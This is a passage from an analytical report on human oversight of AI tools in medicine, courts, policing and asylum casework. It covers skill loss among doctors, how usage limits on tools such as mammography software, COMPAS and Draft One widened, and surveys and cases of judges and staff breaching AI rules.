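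The less experienced doctors in Norway fall between these cases. AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which they found a sizeable polyp from 31.9% to 39.5%. After they lost the tool, the share was 36.3%, but the three doctors who performed few colonoscopies in the final phase had found the fewest polyps at the start. Once the researchers accounted for differences between doctors, almost none of the improvement remained. The tool seems to have helped the doctors without improving their ability to find polyps on their own. There was no clear sign that it had made them worse either, but their patients were older in the final phase, and older patients have more polyps, which could have hidden a small decline. The doctors could also have improved with experience during the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues cite another study in which trainees' detection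 rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, so the lack of progress may have had nothing to do with AI.

Someone who has lost a skill may need only practice, but someone who never learned it has to be taught, so the two problems call for different precautions. Casner and colleagues stress that their fairly reassuring results on hand-flying apply to pilots who had mastered it before they relied on automation, and may not hold if airlines reduce that early training. A court could likewise have new judges work through complete files on their own until they pass a test, and only then give them AI summaries.

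### Reserving a task that people rarely practise

Well-learned physical skills last longest, though they lose precision within weeks or months of little use. The ability to keep track of a complicated situation and work out what has gone wrong can fade substantially in four months. If the Polish result is right, active searching may weaken even sooner, including among people who still do a good deal of unaided work. No study has measured how fast judges lose the ability to assess evidence, and these other skills give only a rough idea of what to expect.

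Reserving a task for people is safest when they do it often and in full. The judge in the roof case assesses evidence in almost every dispute, and so gets plenty of practice as long as the judge works from the documents. The danger is greater when a rule reserves a task for people only in rare or serious cases. Suppose a court lets AI assess the evidence in small claims but not in custody disputes, and a judge hears three custody disputes a year. The judge would work unaided only in the cases where a mistake does the most harm, with very little recent practice. Airline crews face a similar problem when they have to take over an aircraft in trouble from the autopilot, and this problem was central to Bainbridge's argument for regular practice.

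A court with such a rule could also require judges to assess the evidence unaided in some small claims. Nobody knows how many would be enough. The six-month limit for instrument flying is a precedent, but it is only a minimum for being allowed to fly. The captains Haslbeck studied met the requirements of their job and still often flew outside the limits. Monthly practice on complete files seems a sensible starting point, if the court also tests whether it works.

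Skill loss is hard to test for. To have a good chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, from about 28% to 22%, a hospital would need roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies from each period. A group of hospitals could collect that many, but one doctor might do only 100, too few to judge that doctor individually. A court can't check a judge's decision against a laboratory result, so it would need practice files with planted contradictions and missing documents. Planting several of these in each file would give the court more information from fewer files. The court should also test judges before they first receive the AI tool.

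If a court is not prepared to pay for practice and testing, it should reconsider whether to reserve the task at all. In Poland, the lowest of the three detection rates came from doctors who had become used to AI and then worked without it. Chance or a change in patients could explain this. But if the cause was AI's effect on people's habits, having judges rely on AI for most of their reading and then forbidding it at the hardest step could produce worse decisions than allowing AI throughout or never introducing it.

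## Deployed tools whose limits moved

A new machine changes the people who work with it, but what the machine is used for can change too. A court that permits AI summaries this year can't know what its judges will use them for in ten years, but some older tools have records that cover that long a period.

Since 1998, when regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, US radiologists have been permitted to use it only after reading the images unaided. Judges in Wisconsin have faced limits on how they use criminal risk scores since 2016. More recently, some police forces have allowed AI-drafted reports only for minor incidents, and the UK Home Office has let AI summarise asylum interviews but not decide claims. Documents show that some of these limits moved, while in other cases people are only suspected of ignoring them.

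### Mammograms: reading first, marks second

On 26 June 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, a system that scans mammograms and marks possible cancers. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record states that the marks are for the radiologist to look at after the initial reading, which makes the software a second reader.

The instructions for a rival system, Second Look, were more detailed. According to Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK (TM)*, which reproduces the FDA's 2002 approval summary, the radiologist first decides whether the patient needs further tests. The radiologist consults a paper printout of the marks only after making that decision, then looks again at those places on the original film. The radiologist must base the decision on the film, not the printout.

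This order made sense because Second Look missed some cancers and marked many harmless areas. In the maker's tests, it marked the cancer in 791 of 930 mammograms that had led to a diagnosis, so a radiologist who looked only at the marked places could have missed the other 139.

Staff put the printout in the case folder before the radiologist opened it, so only self-discipline kept the radiologist from looking at the marks first.

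The FDA allowed computer-aided detection (CAD) on more types of mammograms before it changed the requirement that an unaided reading come first. Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD enters digital mammography* reports that ImageChecker's approval initially covered only screening mammograms, and that the FDA added diagnostic mammograms, which investigate a suspected problem, three years later. Innolitics' *KODAK MAMMOGRAPHY CAD ENGINE* records that Kodak's system, approved in 2004, covered both types but still required an unaided reading first.

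### Rapid spread without better accuracy

Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, report that use of the software with digital screening mammograms in the United States rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. The increase shows how quickly a tool can become routine, but it doesn't show whether the software took on new tasks.

Payment probably helped. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid about $7 extra per image for using the software, and private insurers paid more than $20. Nobody paid extra for a second radiologist. In a survey of 257 radiologists described by Masud and colleagues, 74% thought a second radiologist improved cancer detection and 55% thought the software did, yet 72% had no second radiologist reading their screening mammograms. In Britain, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram,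 one analysis found that replacing one of them with software would cost an extra £227 to £590 per 1,000 women.

Most practices had already adopted computer-aided detection software when a large study compared accuracy on digital mammograms with and without it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. They caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

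Lehman's team did not assign the software at random, so hospitals that used it may have differed in other ways. The team also did not separate radiologists who looked at the software's marks after their own reading from any who looked at them first. The study is good evidence that the software did not improve accuracy in ordinary use, but it does not show whether the software would have helped if everyone had followed the instructions. In a 2016 survey cited by Masud and colleagues, 92.3% of US digital mammography practices still used it.

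### The pull towards looking at the marks first

Using the software as a second reader takes extra time. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* (Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which radiologists took 25 seconds per mammogram without the software and 45 seconds with it. At that rate, reading 90 mammograms takes half an hour longer with the software.

Showing the marks during the first reading, which radiologists call concurrent reading, can save time instead. In one study listed in Masud and colleagues' table of results, concurrent reading made 20 radiologists 29.2% faster at reading 240 three-dimensional mammograms without making them less accurate.

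Similar pressure arose in lung scanning. Nair, Screaton and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, suggest that having to read each scan twice made radiologists reluctant to use detection software, which led to interest in concurrent reading, where they see the marks during their first read. In the study, trained radiographers, rather than software, marked possible growths before four radiologists read the scans. Average reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes and the share of growths found rose from 77.5% to 90.8%, but false alarms also increased. Software may not have the same effect.

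By 2008, people in the field suspected that some radiologists had stopped waiting. Medical Device Daily reported that recent articles had suggested they were doing this to save time. Pat Milbank, a regulatory consultant, told the newspaper that "the vast majority of radiologists" would follow the label. Neither claim came with a measurement.

The FDA's advisers responded by recommending that makers test their software in both orders, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD* (2008). The FDA had no legal power to require studies of uses outside the label, but makers had little to gain by fighting the agency in court. This suggests one way a boundary can move. People are suspected of ignoring it, regulators ask for evidence about the practice, and good results then support approving the practice.

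Later research doesn't settle how often radiologists looked at the marks first. Schwartz and colleagues measured the time between signed reports for 1,832 mammograms read by ten radiologists. Each additional mark lengthened the reading by about 4%, which is evidence against the theory that radiologists ignored the marks. But these times don't show when a radiologist first looked at the marks. The question could have been answered with a workstation that recorded when each radiologist opened them.

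### How US regulators divide imaging AI by task

The FDA now classifies imaging software mainly by the task it performs, whereas the EU's exemptions for high-risk AI depend partly on whether a system influences the outcome.

| Class | What the software does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Moves cases that look urgent up the reading queue | Normal care continues in parallel and remains the default for every case |
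| Detection | Marks parts of an image that may be abnormal | May not replace a radiologist's review, set the order of cases or recommend a diagnosis |
| Diagnosis | Assesses a lesion that may be cancer | Needs clearance as diagnostic software |

The limit on triage appears in the Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal. The limits on detection come from FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), which moved mammography software into a less strictly regulated category. The FDA has since added a class for software that both detects and diagnoses, so a maker can combine the two tasks if it meets the requirements.

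The 2020 order also shows that the old reading sequence was no longer a general requirement. The FDA was asked about software that displays marks during the normal review, and replied that such software "likely falls within" the detection class. Each product's label must still describe its intended reading sequence, so whether the instructions let a radiologist look at the marks first may depend on the product.

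The FDA's proposal for the change in the Federal Register (2018) listed failure to follow the reading order as misuse that could make readers miss more disease. The agency relied on labels and training to prevent this. One commenter wanted makers to collect data after sale and hospitals to retrain users periodically. The FDA declined to require either, citing nearly 20 years of experience and no reports of problems with these devices in the previous ten years.

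That absence is weak evidence that radiologists followed the reading order. If a radiologist looks at the marks first and then misses an unmarked cancer, the miss looks like any other, so nobody would have a particular reason to report the software.

The evidence of use beyond the label is somewhat better for triage software. In April 2022 the FDA wrote to healthcare providers about tools that flag possible blockages in large arteries of the brain. It warned that providers might not know the tools' intended use, and that relying on them in place of a full reading could lead to missed diagnoses. This warning is stronger evidence than rumours in the trade press, but it doesn't show how common the practice was.

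Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023) report in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* that regulators had not licensed any AI as a first reader, meaning one whose results the radiologist merely checks. They warn that young radiologists working on call might still use AI that way if it had replaced much of their contact with supervisors, but they give no cases to support this prediction.

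### Risk scores after *State v. Loomis*

Criminal risk scores estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. COMPAS, one of the best-known scoring tools, was originally meant to help prison and probation services decide on treatment and supervision. Wisconsin courts then began receiving its scores in presentence reports.

*Machine Bias* (ProPublica, 2016) reports that in 2013 a Wisconsin judge rejected a plea deal for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, after seeing his high COMPAS scores. The judge imposed two years in state prison instead of the year in county jail set out in the deal. At a later hearing, Tim Brennan, one of the creators of COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge reduced the sentence to 18 months and said that it would probably have been 18 months from the start without COMPAS. Few other judges have acknowledged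 how much a tool changed a decision.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after the judge mentioned his high scores, and he argued that he could not challenge a tool whose workings were a trade secret. The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider the scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting conditions of supervision, or assessing whether someone could be supervised safely in the community. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include the scores must also carry written warnings about the tool's weaknesses.

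Two of these questions are nearly the same: whether to imprison an offender, and whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. If a judge uses the score to conclude that safe supervision isn't possible, prison is the obvious alternative, so the score has helped decide on imprisonment through a permitted question. Requiring independent reasons gives an appeal court something to review, but a judge can usually find other reasons for a sentence the score led them to.

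The *Loomis* limits guard against judges relying too much on scores, but research on other tools suggests that judges more often disregard the scores. The only randomised field trial, of bail decisions, found no significant difference in judges' mistakes about who would reoffend. *Man and machine* puts the trial's sample at 1,891. The review also describes 22 observational studies that together found small reductions in imprisonment, but more than half had a serious risk of bias.

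In 2003 Virginia introduced a tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. According to a simulation cited in the review, sentences would have been shorter and reoffending slightly higher if judges had always followed the tool. But judges often overrode it, and its influence declined over time.

Overriding a score can be sensible, because the tools are often wrong. One group of studies in the review tested pretrial tools. Given one defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court and one who did not, the tools would rate the first as higher risk between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

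The move of COMPAS from corrections into sentencing is well documented, as is its effect on Zilly. Studies of average effects give little support to the fear that scores came to dominate judges' decisions. But those studies concern other tools or decisions, and don't show whether Wisconsin's judges have kept to the limits set in *Loomis*.

### Police reports drafted from body cameras

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. The system transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses an LLM to turn the transcript into a draft report. The officer fills in missing details, edits the draft and signs it.

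By default, Axon restricted Draft One to minor incidents and excluded arrests and felonies. Its launch announcement presented this as a starting point. Agencies could get used to the tool, then decide when to extend it with advice from local prosecutors. Some agencies have since expanded its use beyond minor incidents. Such a limit is closer to a trial period than to a judgement that AI should never draft a report on a serious crime.

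Other agencies set few limits from early on. The Associated Press reported in August 2024 that police in Oklahoma City used Draft One only for minor incidents with no arrests, while officers in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, could use it for any kind of case. The default was therefore optional, but this comparison isn't evidence that any of the three departments changed its rule.

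The expected benefit was saving time, but the evidence for it is weak. In a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, Adams and colleagues (2024, *No Man's Hand*) found that AI help did not make officers write reports faster. A department that widened its use of AI to save time may therefore have gained less than it expected, unless newer versions work better.

The risks rise with the seriousness of the incident. A wrong detail may not matter in a report on a lost bicycle, but after a shooting, the officer's account of what they saw and feared may decide whether someone goes to prison. An LLM that works from the audio has no access to what the officer saw. An officer who reads its fluent draft may adopt its version of events, in which case the help with drafting would spill over into testimony.

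Draft One's design also made such changes hard to study. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that the system did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had said the company deliberately designed it this way to spare its customers "disclosure headaches". Without the original draft, a defence lawyer can't tell which sentences the officer wrote and which the AI wrote.

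California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires police reports written with AI to disclose that fact on every page and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm having reviewed the report, and the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

The law doesn't restrict AI to minor incidents. The records kept under it would let researchers count how many reports on serious crimes began as AI drafts each year, and how much officers changed those drafts. Researchers could then measure how far AI use had widened through habit, as well as through changes to the written rules.

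### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office decides whether asylum applicants may stay in the country. Its caseworkers interview applicants and then work from long transcripts. In 2024 the department piloted an LLM tool that summarised these transcripts and another that searched its guidance on conditions in applicants' home countries. The stated limit was that the tools would assist caseworkers but not make decisions.

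The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that AI summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but that 9% of them were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The department removed those faulty summaries from the pilot.

At those rates, summarising 1,000 interviews would save about 383 hours and produce 90 defective summaries. Not all 90 would mislead a reader, because a missing reference is less serious than a false statement. But someone has to find the defective ones, and the time saved in the pilot may not account for all the time that takes. The average time saved also doesn't show whether caseworkers using summaries made different decisions.

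Spillover is a particular risk here because small details can decide an asylum case. If a summary leaves out an applicant's explanation that the police detained them twice, two different arrest dates may look like a contradiction.

When the government published the evaluation in April 2025, it presented both tools as a way to speed up asylum decisions. This was a step from a pilot towards wider use, but the documented change was only in the number of cases, and the stated limit on the task stayed the same. It would be a more serious change if caseworkers stopped reading the transcripts. Busy caseworkers might be suspected of doing so, but that suspicion alone is not evidence that they have.

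### What pushed each limit

| Tool | First stated limit | Documented change | Only suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography software | Marks seen only after an unaided reading of a screening mammogram | Diagnostic mammograms added; concurrent reading accepted within the detection class by 2020 | Radiologists looking at the marks first despite the label |
| COMPAS | Treatment and supervision of offenders | Use in sentencing, which *Loomis* then limited | Judges relying on scores beyond the *Loomis* limits |
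| Draft One | Minor incidents without arrests | Some agencies extended it to more serious cases | Officers signing drafts with little checking |
| Asylum summaries | Summarising but not deciding | A pilot moved towards wider use | Caseworkers reading the summary instead of the transcript |

Insurance payments help explain why American radiologists adopted detection software so widely, but they don't explain any change in reading order, because insurers paid the same whether a radiologist looked at the software's marks first or last. The reason to look early was that it saved the radiologist time.

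Risk scores gave judges one more thing to read, and perhaps to justify disagreeing with, without saving them work, and judges often set the scores aside. If this pattern holds more generally, a court should worry more about tools that let judges skip part of their work than about tools that add an opinion to it. Four tools are too few to establish the pattern, but it fits the incentives.

Vendors can make it easier to widen a tool's use without recommending that anyone break a rule. Axon's default setting came with a suggestion to extend it later. Second Look's printout arrived in the same folder as the films. A summarising tool with an open text box would let a judge ask for an opinion on the witnesses, even if the court's rule prohibited it. A tool that could return only dates and page references would be harder to misuse.

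Poor records let widening go unnoticed, though they probably don't cause it. The FDA could cite an absence of complaints because nobody had routinely recorded the reading order. In a discussion of chest-scanning software, Medical Device Daily reported a concern that second-reader use "may not be adequately controlled at the software level". Makers could have enforced and recorded the reading order by locking the marks until the radiologist had entered a first opinion, although a radiologist in a hurry could still have entered a careless one.

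### Widening that followed evidence

Changing a limit doesn't necessarily mean it had failed. The rule for ImageChecker reflected what software could do in 1998, and keeping it permanently would deny patients better tools. Recent breast-screening trials are the best example of institutions testing a wider role for AI before adopting it.

Screening programmes in Europe commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers tried early on to replace one of them with software. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* describes a 2008 British study in which one radiologist with software did about as well as two without it, though the rate of women called back for further tests was 0.5% higher. But *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a 2012 review, found only four studies that met its standards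 and concluded that they were not enough to settle the question.

A Spanish centre began letting carefully chosen radiologists read breast screening images alone with CAD software. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD with single reader works for breast screening, Spanish say*, other hospitals could do the same only if they had yearly audits showing which radiologists were good enough to work this way.

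The strongest evidence comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The AI therefore did both triage and detection, and it replaced the second radiologist in most cases.

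Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, and false alarms were about equally common in both groups. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. A better test is how many cancers appear between screenings, since these include cancers that the radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 of them per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI was no worse.

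This is good evidence for a change that the 1998 rule would not have allowed. The evidence covers one AI system in one country's screening programme, and the radiologists knew they were in a trial. It doesn't show whether radiologists who read with AI for many years keep their ability to read without it.

Most American practices had adopted detection software years before Lehman's comparison found no benefit. If a trial like MASAI had come first, insurers might have saved a good deal of money. Medicare alone spent about $33.7 million on the software for breast screening in 2008, according to Masud and colleagues.

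Courts could copy the trial's approach, but they would need practice files with planted omissions because judges' mistakes, unlike missed cancers, rarely come to light later. A court that wanted to extend an AI summary tool from small claims to custody disputes could randomly assign judges to read these files with or without the tool. It could then extend the tool's use only if the judges who had it missed no more omissions than those who didn't.

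### Histories without a comparison group

A dated series of rules, approvals and contracts can prove that a limit changed, who changed it and what reasons they gave. The records for mammography software and Draft One do this well. One documented exception is also enough to disprove a claim that a limit is permanent.

These four tools can't show how often limits move, because people write about tools whose limits moved and rarely about one that does the same small job for 20 years. The fact that all four took on wider use is therefore almost no evidence of how likely a court's summarising tool is to do the same. To estimate that, researchers would have to list every tool that courts adopted in a given year and follow all of them, including those whose use never changed and those the courts abandoned.

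Nor can a history on its own show whether widening did harm. Suppose a court extends AI summaries to custody disputes, and successful appeals in those disputes rise from 4% to 6%. The summaries may have caused the increase, but so may a new law or a shortage of judges. If successful appeals rose from 4% to 5% in a similar court that kept the old limit, the better estimate of the effect is:

(6 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 1 percentage point

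This assumes that the two courts would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is more plausible if their appeal rates had moved together for several years beforehand. The calculation also needs figures from before the change, which a court won't have if it starts keeping records only after judges have begun to use the summaries in custody disputes.

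## Surveys and case reports of breaches

Nobody recorded how often radiologists looked at the software's marks too early, or whether Wisconsin's judges kept to the limits in *Loomis*. Surveys can fill some of these gaps by asking people what they have done. Case reports can show how a particular failure happened, although only some failures are discovered.

### Employees who use AI

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the survey with partial funding from the accounting firm KPMG. Almost half of the employees who used AI said they had used it in ways that went against their employer's policies or guidelines, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own.

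Kim and colleagues, in their paper on ICML, describe the first result as roughly half of employees in a study of 48,340 people. This makes breaches sound more common than they were. Only 32,352 of the respondents were employees, and 27% of employees never used AI at work. Among employees who used it, 44% reported going against a policy, which is about 32% of all employees (0.73 × 44). The 44% includes people who answered "rarely". About 31% of AI users answered "sometimes" or more often.

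Among AI users whose employers had banned generative AI, 67% reported uploading company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools, compared with 56% of those whose employers had a policy guiding its use and 33% of those whose employers had no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. But employers may have introduced bans because their staff were already misusing AI, and only 6% of employees reported a ban. At ICML, by contrast, fewer reviewers admitted forbidden use under a total ban than under the permissive policy.

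The 33% figure also shows a problem with the measure, because employees can't break an AI policy that doesn't exist. Some of this behaviour may have been unwise without being a breach. Even where a policy existed, an employee who pasted a customer list into ChatGPT broke a rule about data, not one about which tasks need a human. The survey is therefore good evidence that people often ignore rules on AI, but weak evidence about breaches involving tasks reserved for humans.

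The survey results could be too high or too low. The researchers recruited people through online panels, whose members probably use AI more than average, but some people probably hid their breaches, as some reviewers at ICML seem to have done. Many also didn't know the rules: 19% of employees couldn't say whether their employer had a policy on generative AI, and 56% of AI users had used it at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

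In the survey, fewer than half of employees in health and social care used AI at work, among the lowest rates of any sector. After accounting for how often people used AI, the researchers found no differences between industries in inappropriate or complacent use. Health workers who use AI may therefore misuse it about as often as AI users in other industries. But this group includes receptionists and social workers as well as doctors. The questions also did not distinguish doctors who used an unapproved chatbot to write a letter from doctors who asked it for a diagnosis, and only asking for a diagnosis would break a rule that reserves diagnosis for people.

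### What federal judges say they do

In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) asked US federal judges about specific tasks. In December 2025 they emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges in the courts they studied, and 112 (22.3%) replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one of 12 named AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

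The survey then asked the judges to tick, on a list of tasks, every one for which they used AI in their judicial work. The table compares some of the answers with the rule in the roof case, which did not apply to any of these judges.

| Task | Judges who reported it, out of 110 | Rule in the roof case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 (30.0%) | Permitted |
| Reviewing documents, such as searching them or asking questions about them | 17 (15.5%) | Depends on the question |
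| Editing documents filed in cases | 3 (2.7%) | Permitted |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 2 (1.8%) | Reserved |
| Informing decisions | 5 (4.5%) | Unclear |
| Making decisions | 2 (1.8%) | Reserved |

If the rule had applied to them, between two and nine of the 110 judges would have breached it through the last three tasks. The exact number depends on how much the answers overlap and what "informing" meant. Some of the 17 who reviewed documents with AI might also have breached it, for instance by asking the AI which witness had contradicted themselves.

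The survey measured AI use but did not compare each judge's answers with the rules that bound them, so it did not measure breaches. It also asked what judges allowed their staff to do. A third permitted AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it and 24.1% had no official policy. Judges' comments show that many of these policies permitted AI for some tasks and prohibited it for others. One judge who chose "formally prohibited" still let clerks use AI for legal research, and one who encouraged AI had a firm rule against using it to write orders or opinions.

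Judges probably underreported sensitive uses. The survey promised confidentiality but required an email address, and it arrived about two months after a senator had questioned two judges about AI errors in their orders. Fifteen judges said they didn't use AI in their work, though they had reported in an earlier answer that they used at least one of the tools. Three of those judges had reported weekly use. The survey could still overstate the overall rate of use if judges interested in AI were more likely to reply.

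Judges may know even less about their staff's use of AI. About 40% said that other people in their chambers used AI for legal research, but some wrote that they didn't know whether their clerks used it. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss their clerks' AI use than to believe in use that never happened. AI research can also reach a judge from outside the court. One respondent used no AI tools but had a spouse who used them and passed on the findings.

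### Interviews with early adopters

*Judicial use of generative AI*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), summarises one-hour interviews with 13 state and federal judges in October and November 2025. NCSC carried out the project with the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells AI tools for legal research. All 13 judges used AI, but the researchers chose them because they were known as early adopters, so the interviews can't show how common AI use is among other judges.

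According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, judges said they used AI mostly for low-risk work such as planning speeches and training events. Some had also tried summarising documents, thinking up questions for lawyers, or drafting an opinion after deciding the case themselves. Several said they avoided AI for legal research because checking the answers took as much time as the tool saved.

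All of the judges insisted that a human must decide each case. Most of them probably follow that principle, but a judge who had let a chatbot decide a case would be unlikely to tell researchers, even anonymously. The interviews also didn't measure breaches, because the judges described their own habits rather than their compliance with a rule. Of the surveys described here, the one at ICML comes closest to measuring breaches of a task-level boundary, because it asked people working under a known policy which of the prohibited tasks they had used an LLM for.

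### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

On 20 July 2025, a federal court in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law banning diversity programmes in public schools, News From The States reported. According to MeriTalk, the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law, and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

The defendants asked the court to correct the order, and the court replaced it three days after issuing it. The judge, Wingate (2025), later explained in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order by compiling public information from the case file. Drafts in Wingate's chambers normally go through several reviews, including a citation check, but the court published an early draft of this order that had not gone through them.

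The letter mentions no rule about clerks' use of AI, so the clerk may not have broken one. Wingate blamed the missing review and said the errors had not affected the core legal reasoning or the result. A second clerk must now review every draft independently, and staff must attach printed copies of every case the draft cites. The printouts will reveal an invented precedent, but to catch a mistake like the four irrelevant declarations, the second clerk has to check the case file.

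In the other order, issued in New Jersey on 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a class action against the drug company CorMedix. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that a lawyer for the company then wrote to the court about a series of errors, including misattributed quotes. The letter did not mention AI. The judge withdrew the decision in July.

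Neals later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone, and that the court had released the decision by mistake. The intern violated both the law school's policy and the chambers' policy, but FedScoop reports that the chambers' ban on using AI for research and drafting had only been verbal. Neals then put the ban in writing and introduced several levels of review for opinions.

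In late August, Neals issued a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the case. This suggests that the intern's research had not determined the outcome, although a judge may be reluctant to reverse his own ruling.

The New Jersey case is a clear breach of a rule, but the court in the roof case would have let the intern use an approved AI tool for research. The mistaken quotes could still have reached the public if nobody checked them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* says that staff in both courts used AI to draft the orders, whereas Neals's letter describes the intern's task as research. The difference matters in a court that permits AI for research but not for drafting.

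Neither judge's chambers had national guidance to rely on, because the federal courts issued their interim guidance on 31 July 2025, after both decisions had gone out. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the guidance consists of general suggestions and allows experiments with AI.

### Later cases in Quebec and South Africa

The evidence about the Quebec judgment is thinner. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, a lawyer's commentary, Lee (2026) says the newspaper La Presse reported in March 2026 that a judge had used AI to write a judgment that cited invented cases. If so, nobody looked up the cases before the judgment was issued. Quebec's courts had not yet adopted their joint guidelines. Lee doesn't say who found the errors or whether the court corrected the judgment.

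*AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) describes *Absa Bank v Masina*, a South African case decided in August 2026 in which the judge disclosed using AI. Absa wanted to repossess a Mercedes because Masina had fallen behind on payments, but Masina said the bank had failed to count some manual payments. Judge Wentzel-Thompson asked ChatGPT to reconcile Masina's payment records with the bank's ledger, found that the bank had counted the payments, and ordered Masina to return the car.

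According to the judgment, ChatGPT produced the reconciliation, and the judge had "interrogated" it and was satisfied it was accurate. South Africa's judiciary had no final national AI policy to breach, only a draft that its judges had resolved in July to finalise.

This would be a breach in the roof case, because whether the bank had counted the payments was a disputed question of evidence. But AI can do this kind of task with relatively little risk if someone checks its work. Each payment either appears in the ledger or doesn't, and Masina's side knows from the disclosure exactly what to check. A reserved task can therefore be easier to check than a permitted one, such as a general summary.

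AI errors can also enter a judgment through the parties' lawyers. The ABA Journal reports that an appeals court in the US state of Georgia overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law. The report doesn't say who wrote the passage citing it. If a judge copies invented cases from a lawyer's draft, the court's rules on its own use of AI don't prevent the error, because nobody at the court used AI.

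### How the errors reached the public

In both American cases, a junior staff member used the AI, the court published the decision by mistake, and a party's lawyers found the errors. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show weaknesses that other courts could share.

A verbal rule is especially unreliable for interns, who may stay for only a few months. Someone has to tell each new intern the rule, and nobody can later prove what that person said. A written rule doesn't solve this if staff don't read or understand it. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, 45.5% of judges said their court's administration had not provided AI training. New York's courts require judges and staff to complete training before they use generative AI, according to Lebovits (2026), in *AI and the Courts*.

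Delegation can also hide the use of AI from the person who needs to check the work. Several judges in the NCSC interviews said they treat AI like a judicial intern, meaning they don't rely on it for answers they couldn't judge themselves. In New Jersey, an intern used AI without telling anyone. A judge might reasonably have been less suspicious of the intern's research than of research known to come from ChatGPT.

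Using AI as the final check is risky too. In *Mavundla v MEC*, a South African case from January 2025 that Mawson describes, only two of the nine cases cited by one side's lawyers existed. The judge tested ChatGPT by asking about one of the citations the court couldn't verify, and ChatGPT wrongly said the case was real and relevant. A legal database is a much better check on citations because it holds the actual cases, but a judge can't use it to find out whether AI has weighed the evidence.

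### Breaches that nobody notices

Invented citations are unusually easy to detect because anyone with a legal database can look up a case, and the losing side has a strong reason to do so. If the judge in the roof case asked an LLM which witness to believe and then wrote a careful judgment citing real cases, neither side would have any obvious way to find out.

Lee argues that a citation that doesn't check out is the only reliable sign of a judge's AI use. Lebovits, a New York judge, lists other warning signs, such as shallow reasoning and inconsistent dates, but warns that they are not proof and that careful editing can remove them. The known cases therefore overrepresent careless use. They also overrepresent disputes in which both sides have lawyers. In the Los Angeles debt cases, where 94% of defendants never respond, usually nobody would be there to complain about a false statement in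 a judgment.

The number of known cases can even fall while the number of breaches rises. As a rough model:

known cases = breaches × share with an invented citation × share of those that someone notices

Suppose judges let AI decide 1,000 cases in a year, 4% of the judgments contain an invented citation, and lawyers notice half of these. The public would learn of 20 cases. If judges later let AI decide 3,000 cases a year, but better tools reduce the share with invented citations to 0.4%, the public would learn of only six, even though breaches had tripled.

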